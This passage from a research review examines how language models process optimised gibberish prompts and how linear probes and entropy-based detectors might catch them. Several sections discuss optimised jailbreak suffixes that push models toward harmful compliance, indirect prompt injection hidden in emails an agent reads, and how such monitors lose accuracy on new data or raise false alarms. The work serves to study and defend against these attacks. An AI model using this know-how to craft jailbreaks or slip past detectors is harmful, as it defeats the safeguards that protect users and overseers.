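The four researchers also labelled the tokens they thought were important while looking at the continuation. These tokens had a median of 2 substitutes, compared with 15 for the others. So the twins are partly intelligible to someone who already knows what they produce, but this does not mean that a person could predict the continuation from the twin alone.

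Rakotonirina and colleagues found that the order of the tokens before the last one matters, although they had expected these tokens to work as an unordered list of keywords. When they shuffled the tokens, keeping the last one in place raised the average overlap with the original continuation only from 0.03 to 0.06 out of 1. Short sequences inside the twins, such as the pieces of a split word, may need to stay together. Among neighbouring token pairs that occurred in the training text in either order, the twin's order was the more common one 60.5% of the time.

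### The same changes to natural prompts

Rakotonirina and colleagues repeated these tests on the natural prompts, which contained even more unnecessary material. They could delete at least one token from more than 99.5% of the prompts, and 61% of a prompt on average, without changing the continuation. The shortened prompts were often lists of words rather than sentences.

The natural prompts are about four times as long as the twins, so one would expect more of them to contain a deletable token. Looking only at their last ten tokens makes the comparison fairer. The researchers also tested five other models, including three from the OLMo family:

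| Model | Pairs | Twins with a deletable token | Natural prompts with a deletable token in the last ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,473 | 60% | 95% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 208 | 73% | 95% |
| Pythia-12B | 129 | 86% | 99% |
| OLMo-1B | 500 | 60% | 97% |
| OLMo-7B | 115 | 60% | 98% |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 104 | 27% | 90% |

In every model, deletable tokens were more common near the end of natural prompts than in their optimised twins. The difference was largest in the only instruction-tuned model, where most twins had no deletable tokens.

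Natural prompts also contain fillers and keywords, and they depend on the last token even more than the twins do. Shortened natural prompts are no more robust to shuffling than the twins. Their average overlap was 0.02 when every token was shuffled and 0.03 when the last token stayed in place.

Damage could affect optimised and natural prompts similarly even if the model processes them differently, because any model that predicts the next token from the last position will probably be sensitive to the token there. The keywords are better evidence of similar computation. If an optimised prompt worked through an unrelated mechanism, there would be no obvious reason for it to work with "Iran" in place of "Tehran".

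### How much each token contributes

Melamed, McCabe and Huang measured the effect of deleting a token on the whole distribution of continuations, instead of checking for one exact continuation. If p₋ᵢ is the prompt p without token i, the token's influence is

sᵢ = KL(p ‖ p₋ᵢ)

In both twins and natural prompts, one token usually has far more influence than the rest, and most have little. In the web-address example from Pythia-1.4B, the most influential tokens in the natural prompt are the final full stop (4.0 nats), "Construct" (2.0) and "book" (1.7). In the twin, they are the closing "?)." (3.7), "URL" (2.7) and ":**" (0.8). "URL" is the twin's clearest reference to a web address, so its high score fits the idea of keywords.

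Below the top rank, nouns are the most common type of token in every model, and natural prompts follow a similar pattern. The score can understate the importance of tokens that can substitute for each other. If a twin contained both "URL" and "website", deleting either one might change little because the other would still be there. Both would then seem unimportant even if the twin needed at least one of them to work. The greedy deletion that Rakotonirina and colleagues used avoids this problem because it tests each further deletion on the already shortened prompt.

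### Gibberish that carries a sentence's content

In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) searched for strings with a different objective. They asked two models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-7B, to turn each candidate string back into ordinary language, and kept the candidates that made the original sentence most probable. This search selects optimised prompts for preserving a sentence's content, not for leading to the same continuation.

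One sentence in the data is "Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms." The optimised version keeps the three numbers and the words "collected", "starfish", "seastar" and "arms", but surrounds them with text such as "algebra dinner" and "WriteStatus".

To test whether models could use these strings, the researchers asked ordinary questions about them. One set of questions concerned invented facts, so that models could not answer from memory, and another used 100 easy maths problems. They also tested the strings from which the search had started, which contain the original words in random order with exclamation marks inserted. These are average accuracies for five models that took no part in the search, including GPT-4o:

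| Text given to the model | Invented facts | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 98% | 88% |
| Optimised strings | 80% | 54% |
| Shuffled words with exclamation marks | 54% | 27% |

The optimised strings did much better than the shuffled words, so the search had added something useful beyond a list of keywords. They also worked on models that had not influenced the search, so their effect probably does not depend on a quirk of one model's weights. They still lost much of the maths content, perhaps because a problem depends on how several statements fit together.

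Duan and colleagues also used optimised prompts as training data. They took about 1,000 instructions with carefully written answers, had GPT-4 shorten the instructions, and replaced each one with an optimised version, leaving the answers in ordinary language. They then fine-tuned three base models on this data and compared them with copies trained on the natural instructions. Another model judged the outputs head to head, and the versions trained on optimised instructions won 49.8% of the time for Llama-3-8B, 47.1% for Gemma-2-9B and 52.2% for Llama-3-70B, where 50% would mean equal quality.

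On MixEval, a collection of questions with known answers, the researchers also report results for training with random tokens in place of the instructions and with no instructions at all:

| Instructions in the training data | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 55.7% | 60.5% | 76.0% |
| Optimised | 54.7% | 60.5% | 74.8% |
| None | 51.6% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
| Random tokens | 49.9% | 52.6% | 62.7% |

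Training the two smaller models without instructions came within about four points of training them with natural instructions, so they must have learned much of what they needed from the answers. Only Llama-3-70B shows a large advantage for optimised instructions over none. The fine-tuning results are therefore weaker evidence than the question-answering results that models understand the optimised strings.

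In a second training experiment, the researchers converted maths problems into optimised versions, 1,333 for training and 654 for testing. Models trained on the optimised problems averaged 31.8% on optimised test problems, compared with 20.6% for models trained on the natural versions. Training can therefore make models better at processing optimised strings, which suggests that the strings have regularities of their own. The researchers caution that the benefits do not always carry over between tasks.

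The paper argues that models process optimised prompts by filtering out noise and inferring how the remaining words fit together. Deleting a word that also appears in the original sentence usually changes the final hidden state more than deleting another token, which supports the first claim. The evidence for the second is weaker. In logit lens readings from middle layers, some words seem to return to their original order, but the two printed examples also repeat many of the input words, a known problem with this method.

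The strings also depend heavily on the original sentences. When Duan and colleagues started the search without the original words and prevented it from using them, the results were much worse. This fits the idea that optimised prompts rely on ordinary words, but it also means that these strings are less strange than a typical evil twin.

### Changes before the reply begins

*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, October 2026) connects optimised text to concepts that models also use when reading ordinary text. For the study, language models wrote about two million short stories illustrating 1,036 pairs of opposing concepts, such as honesty and deception. For each pair, the difference between the mean hidden states on the two sets of stories gives a direction that tracks the concept.

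They then compared harmful requests with and without an optimised suffix, a string of gibberish added to make the model comply. In three instruction-tuned models, they read the hidden state at the last token before the reply. The suffix had already shifted this state along safety-related directions, towards concepts such as generating harmful content and disclosing secrets.

To test whether the shift along a direction was only a side effect, the researchers also steered the models the opposite way. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully replies served the harmful requests, this lowered Qwen3-8B's average from 0.53 to 0.08, while random directions of matched strength lowered it only to 0.38. Llama-3.1-8B's average fell from 0.34 to 0.20, and random directions barely changed it. The models did not refuse harmless requests more often.

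The directions come from readable stories, so these shifts are evidence that optimised text can act through representations that ordinary text also uses. However, Scherbakov and colleagues highlight the largest shifts among 1,036 directions, and they warn that a strong reading may come from a related concept instead of the named one. Their main comparison is between a suffix and no suffix, so it doesn't show how much unoptimised gibberish would shift the same directions. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) found in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* that such optimised suffixes have an unusually strong influence, through attention, on the last tokens before the reply.

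### A separate pathway or ordinary processing?

Kervadec and colleagues, who proposed the separate pathway, also co-wrote the paper that favours ordinary processing. The two accounts make different sense of the evidence:

| Finding | Separate pathway | Ordinary processing of odd input |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised and natural prompts share few active neurons | Expected | Possible, because different words activate different neurons |
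| Twins contain keywords related to the continuation | Not explained | Expected |
| Twins and natural prompts react similarly to deletion, replacement and shuffling | Possible if both pathways have the same weaknesses | Expected |
| Zeroing the coordinates that identify twins affects both prompt types similarly | Counts against a pathway that depends on those coordinates | Expected |
| Some optimised prompts work on other models | Possible if models develop similar pathways | Possible if models read words in similar ways |
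| Soft prompts work without containing any words | Possible | Not explained by keywords |

Kervadec and colleagues support their case with evidence besides neuron overlap. Within each prompt type, templates with more similar embeddings gave the same answer more often, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.78. Between types, the correlations were only −0.06 to 0.30. If the model treated all prompts alike, one might expect embedding similarity to predict matching answers across types as well. Machine-generated prompts also strongly activated more neurons in the first layer of OPT-1.3b than human prompts did, and somewhat more in the last.

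Their human templates may exaggerate the contrast. Most are near-paraphrases of each other, so they share words and should activate many of the same neurons. A fairer comparison would use human prompts for the same task with no words in common, or telegraphic ones like Rakotonirina and colleagues' shortened sentences. If these also shared few active neurons with the usual templates, low overlap would not indicate a separate pathway. The extra activity in the first layer could likewise be a response to unusual tokens or vectors.

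In the 2023 study, attention seemed to fall on fewer tokens in machine-generated prompts than in natural ones. Kervadec and colleagues suggested that the search might have put useful information into only some of the five positions, which is close to the later result of the deletion experiments on evil twins.

For optimised prompts made of tokens, ordinary processing explains more of the evidence and needs fewer assumptions. It also fits the finding that models can answer questions about Duan and colleagues' strings, since those strings retain many of the original words. The case for ordinary processing is weaker for soft prompts, which differed most from human prompts in the 2023 study. Soft prompts have no tokens to delete or replace with related words, so Rakotonirina and colleagues' experiments do not cover them. A model could process token gibberish in the ordinary way and soft prompts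 differently.

The two studies also used different models, tasks and search objectives, and neither repeated the other's measurements. Researchers could settle part of the disagreement by measuring neuron overlap between the 208 evil twins and their natural partners, in both full and shortened form. If overlap rose as they removed fillers from the twins, the fillers would account for some of the apparent separation. If it stayed low when the remaining words were closely related in meaning, that would strengthen the case for a separate pathway.

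## Do the findings extend to other kinds of optimised prompt?

The two probing studies covered only three search algorithms and fairly small models. Kervadec and colleagues used AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, and Melamed, McCabe and Huang used GCG on models with up to 3 billion. There appears to be no published replication on larger models or with other search algorithms.

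Model size is mainly a practical obstacle. GCG needs a lot of memory and computing time on a large model, but a linear probe needs only the activations. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained probes to detect a different property on an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. A different algorithm could matter more, because several newer ones produce prompts that look nothing like an evil twin.

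### Readable optimised prompts

Suppose someone wants a question that leads a model to answer "Roger Federer". GCG looks for whatever string makes the answer most probable, whether or not anyone would write it. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, also take into account how probable the question itself is as text:

P(question | answer) ∝ P(answer | question) × P(question)

For example, suppose a gibberish string leads to the answer with probability 0.9 and a readable question with probability 0.6. GCG would choose the gibberish. But if the model assigns the gibberish a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ and the question 10⁻¹⁵, the product of the prompt's probability and the answer's probability given that prompt is about 7 × 10²⁴ times larger for the question.

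BayesPrompt samples questions from this distribution by a random walk. A second model, trained on reversed text so that it can work backwards from an answer, supplies the starting question. Each step proposes replacing one or two tokens, inserting one or deleting one. The algorithm accepts a change from question q to question q′ with probability

min( 1, π(q′) Q(q | q′) / (π(q) Q(q′ | q)) )

Here π is the product above, and Q(q′ | q) is the probability of proposing q′ when the current question is q. The rule favours improvements but sometimes accepts a worse question, so the walk can leave a local maximum.

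The researchers tested BayesPrompt on a version of Llama-3.2-1B with 371 answers. For the answer Federer, one of its samples was "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page". A language model judged BayesPrompt's question the most plausible of four in 329 cases, and chose one from GCG or two other optimisers in the remaining 42. The judge was told to favour natural questions, which helped BayesPrompt. GCG's strings still made the answers more probable, and some of BayesPrompt's samples were poor, such as "was the and fought in ww1 together too?"

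Language models can also improve prompts by rewriting them. In *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a system attempts a few tasks, and a language model reads a record of its attempts, scores and error messages and proposes a revised prompt. GEPA keeps the revised prompt if it scores higher on those tasks. To avoid getting stuck on one approach, it also continues to develop prompts that are the best on some examples, even if their average score is lower.

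One of GEPA's starting prompts was a single line asking for a search query. GEPA turned it into about a page of advice, which included looking for related facts that the first search had missed. Across six tasks, GEPA did 6% better on average than a standard reinforcement learning method, which changes the model's weights, and it needed up to 35 times fewer trial runs.

### Pruned and irrelevant prompts

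In *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, Wang, Hu and Bing (2025) made readable prompts work better by deleting parts of them. Their algorithm, PromptQuine, starts from a prompt that contains worked examples of a task and deletes tokens without adding or reordering any. It creates many copies with different tokens missing, scores them on a small set of labelled examples, and makes further deletions in the best ones.

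The researchers report that the pruned prompts match or beat prompts from leading optimisers on several tasks. In a pilot study with a simpler search, they shortened a well-known instruction to "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer", which raised InstructGPT's accuracy on arithmetic problems from 81.5% to 86.7%. The shortened instruction is ungrammatical, but all its words are common.

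Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched for readable instructions that have nothing to do with the task. A language model wrote 24 candidates based on things like a persona, a ritual or a tone of voice, and a filter rejected any that contained words related to the task. The researchers tested the candidates, had the language model write 24 variations on the best five, and repeated this for three rounds. These are average accuracies over seven sets of questions:

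| Model | Best general-purpose prompt | Prompt optimised with knowledge of the task | Spurious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8% | 39.6% | 42.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.9% | 34.1% | 37.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.1% | 68.0% | 73.2% |

The comparison does not include irrelevant prompts chosen without a search, so it is unclear how much the search contributed. The prompts' answer-format requirements may explain some of the gain. When the researchers searched for gibberish prompts that kept just enough English to specify the answer format, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.2% on difficult science questions, compared with 54.4% for readable spurious prompts. Judging from the scores, the test set probably had only 90 questions, so this difference means little.

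Gibberish worked less well for more specific behaviour. On the same questions, the researchers searched for prompts that would make Qwen3.5-27B always choose option A. Readable spurious prompts achieved this 99.7% of the time and gibberish only 56.7%.

### What a probe trained on gibberish should do

Suppose researchers trained a probe on evil twins and natural prompts, then applied it unchanged to these other kinds. Its answers should depend on which signal it had learned:

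| Prompts | If it reads rare tokens | If it reads disordered text | If it reads optimisation itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| BayesPrompt samples | Natural | Mostly natural | Optimised |
| GEPA's instructions | Natural | Natural | Optimised |
| PromptQuine's pruned prompts | Natural | Optimised | Optimised |
| Readable spurious prompts | Natural | Natural | Optimised |
| Gibberish spurious prompts | Optimised | Optimised | Optimised |

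The pruned prompts are especially useful because they separate the effect of rarity from that of disorder. If the probe labelled the other readable prompts "natural", the result would be harder to interpret, because the probe might also have learned a pattern specific to GCG.

The last column needs careful interpretation because a probe cannot detect how a prompt was produced. A hidden state depends only on the model and the text, so if a person and a search algorithm produce the same sentence, the hidden states are identical. For example, GCG left GPT-4's prompt "Calculate 7 multiplied by 5." unchanged. "Optimisation itself" can therefore only mean an effect that successful searches tend to produce, such as unusually strong control over the output. A good prompt written by a person might have the same effect, and the probe would then classify it as optimised too.

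Such an effect may not exist for every kind of prompt. A spurious prompt comes before the question, so the hidden state at its last token contains no information about the question. Yet how well the prompt works depends heavily on the question. OLMo-3-7B scored 14% on school maths problems with prompts found for medical questions, compared with 90% with prompts found for the maths problems. It is hard to see what the two sets of prompts would have in common that a probe could detect as "optimised".

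Each search by Batorski and colleagues produces about 96 candidate prompts, all from the same language model and under the same rules, so the worst candidates are a good control group for the best. Researchers could rescore the candidates on new questions, to remove those that had scored well by luck, and train a probe to separate the best from the worst. If the probe also worked on tasks and searches absent from its training, that would be much better evidence of a signal for optimisation than success on evil twins, because both groups would be ordinary, readable text.

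### Probes as detectors

The classifier that Melamed, McCabe and Huang propose for catching optimised jailbreaks could alert a provider before the model has fully processed a prompt. It would need little extra computation, since the model computes the activations anyway and the probe adds only a weighted sum. But they did not test it on jailbreaks, and they trained their probe to recognise optimised text, not a harmful purpose. It might therefore also flag harmless optimised prompts, such as the evil twin of a request for a bookshop's web address.

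The closest test to cover several search algorithms uses the model's output instead of a probe. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) measured how uncertain a model is about the next token at each point in a prompt. Their detector takes the system prompt as a baseline, keeps a running total of how far the uncertainty departs from it in one direction, and flags the prompt when the total is large.

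Researchers tested a detector on 1,012 prompts with optimised endings from five algorithms, including GCG, and on 1,012 harmless prompts chosen to control for perplexity. On LLaMA-2-7B it reached an AUC of 0.88. So there is a usable signal that isn't specific to GCG, although a single AUC over all five algorithms could hide large differences between them. A probe for optimised prompts should be tested more strictly, by training it on prompts from all but one algorithm and testing it on prompts from the one left out.

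### What happens on new datasets

Such a test matters because probes for malicious requests can lose much of their accuracy on new datasets. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the last token's hidden state to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Accuracy was over 98% on held-out prompts from the same datasets. The researchers describe drops of 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets, but their detailed results show drops of 4 to 21 points on harmless prompts and 56 to 99 on harmful ones. One classifier for Gemma-3-27B detected none of the harmful requests in a new dataset.

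These figures may somewhat understate how well the probes work. Each new dataset contained only one class, so a probe that had shifted towards answering "harmless" would do well on a harmless dataset and badly on a harmful one, even if it still gave harmful requests higher scores. Low accuracy could therefore mean either that the probe had lost the signal or that its threshold was badly placed.

Other experiments in the same study show more directly that the probes relied on the wording of requests rather than their harmfulness. GPT-4o replaced the harmful part of each request and left the rest unchanged, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still labelled 63–92% of these harmless requests as malicious. When GPT-4o also rephrased the requests, most of the errors disappeared. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as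 well as the probes on the original datasets.

AUC avoids the problem with thresholds. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used it to test probes on 18 datasets, leaving each out of training in turn, though the published results merge two very similar datasets. For Llama-3.1-8B, AUC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets and 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training. The probes therefore learned something general as well as shortcuts specific to the datasets.

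*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, October 2026) improved such probes by following the user's message with a short instruction to classify the input. The probe reads the hidden state at the end of this instruction. The system then discards the instruction, so the reply does not change. On datasets not used in training, this raised average AUC by 3.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.2 for Gemma-4-12B, but only 0.6 for Qwen3.5-9B, whose probe was already close to the maximum.

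Asking the model to choose between "A" and "B", without explaining the letters, worked about as well as asking for "malicious" or "benign". The improvement seems to depend more on the instruction's format than on its content. The same technique would also remove the last-token confound in evil twins.

Dong and colleagues report stronger results for *indirect prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Their probes predict whether the latest material contains an injected instruction, regardless of whether the agent obeys it. They tested the probes on eight models, using attacks, agent instructions and types of task that were all absent from training. The best layer of each model gave an AUC of 0.93 to 0.98, but these figures are slightly too high because they chose the layer by its score on the same test.

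The task may also be easier than recognising harmful requests. Clean and injected material came from the same simulated environments, so the probe had fewer accidental differences to learn, and an instruction in the middle of an email is a fairly specific target. A probe trained on Qwen3-8B worked about as well on other models' agent transcripts as those models' own probes. A small open model might therefore be able to screen prompts for a larger one, though nobody seems to have tried this with evil twins.

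### False alarms and base rates

Even a probe that works well on new data may be a poor alarm, because optimised prompts are probably rare in ordinary use. If a share π of all prompts are optimised, the probe catches a share t of these, and it wrongly flags a share f of the others, then

share of alarms that are correct = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

There seems to be no published estimate of π, so the values below are assumptions. Take a probe that catches 95% of optimised prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million prompts, it would produce these alarms:

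| Optimised prompts | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 20% | 190,000 | 8,000 | 96% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The first row matches the evil-twin experiments, which used equal numbers of twins and natural prompts. The second is close to Dong and colleagues' data for one of their models, where 16–25% of the examples contained an injection. In the last row, one prompt in 10,000 is optimised, and more than 99% of the alarms are false although the probe is just as accurate.

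For half the alarms in the last row to be correct, the probe could wrongly flag only about one natural prompt in 10,500. The evil-twin dataset is too small to show that a probe is this reliable. Its largest set for any open model has 1,156 natural prompts. Even if a probe wrongly flagged none of them, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.26% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval), or 2,600 false alarms per million natural prompts.

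The false-alarm rate also depends on what people send. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four models. The probes flagged 59–81% of the harmful requests in a new dataset and only 0–3% of ordinary instructions, but also 29–42% of harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous. If 1% of prompts were harmless garbled text, such as error logs, and a probe that detects gibberish flagged a third of them, that would add about 3,300 false alarms per million prompts.

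A provider can't assume that a threshold set on one dataset will work on others. When Tsatsos chose a threshold that caught 90% of harmful requests in one dataset, it caught only 19–34% in another. Replacing the model was less of a problem, since probes trained on a base model had nearly the same or slightly higher AUC on later versions trained from it.

False alarms matter less if an alarm leads only to a second check. Suppose the check confirms 90% of the correct alarms in the last row of the table and 1% of the false ones. That would leave about 86 correct alarms and 100 false ones, so 46% would be correct. This assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. If both respond to garbled text, the second will confirm many of the first one's false alarms.
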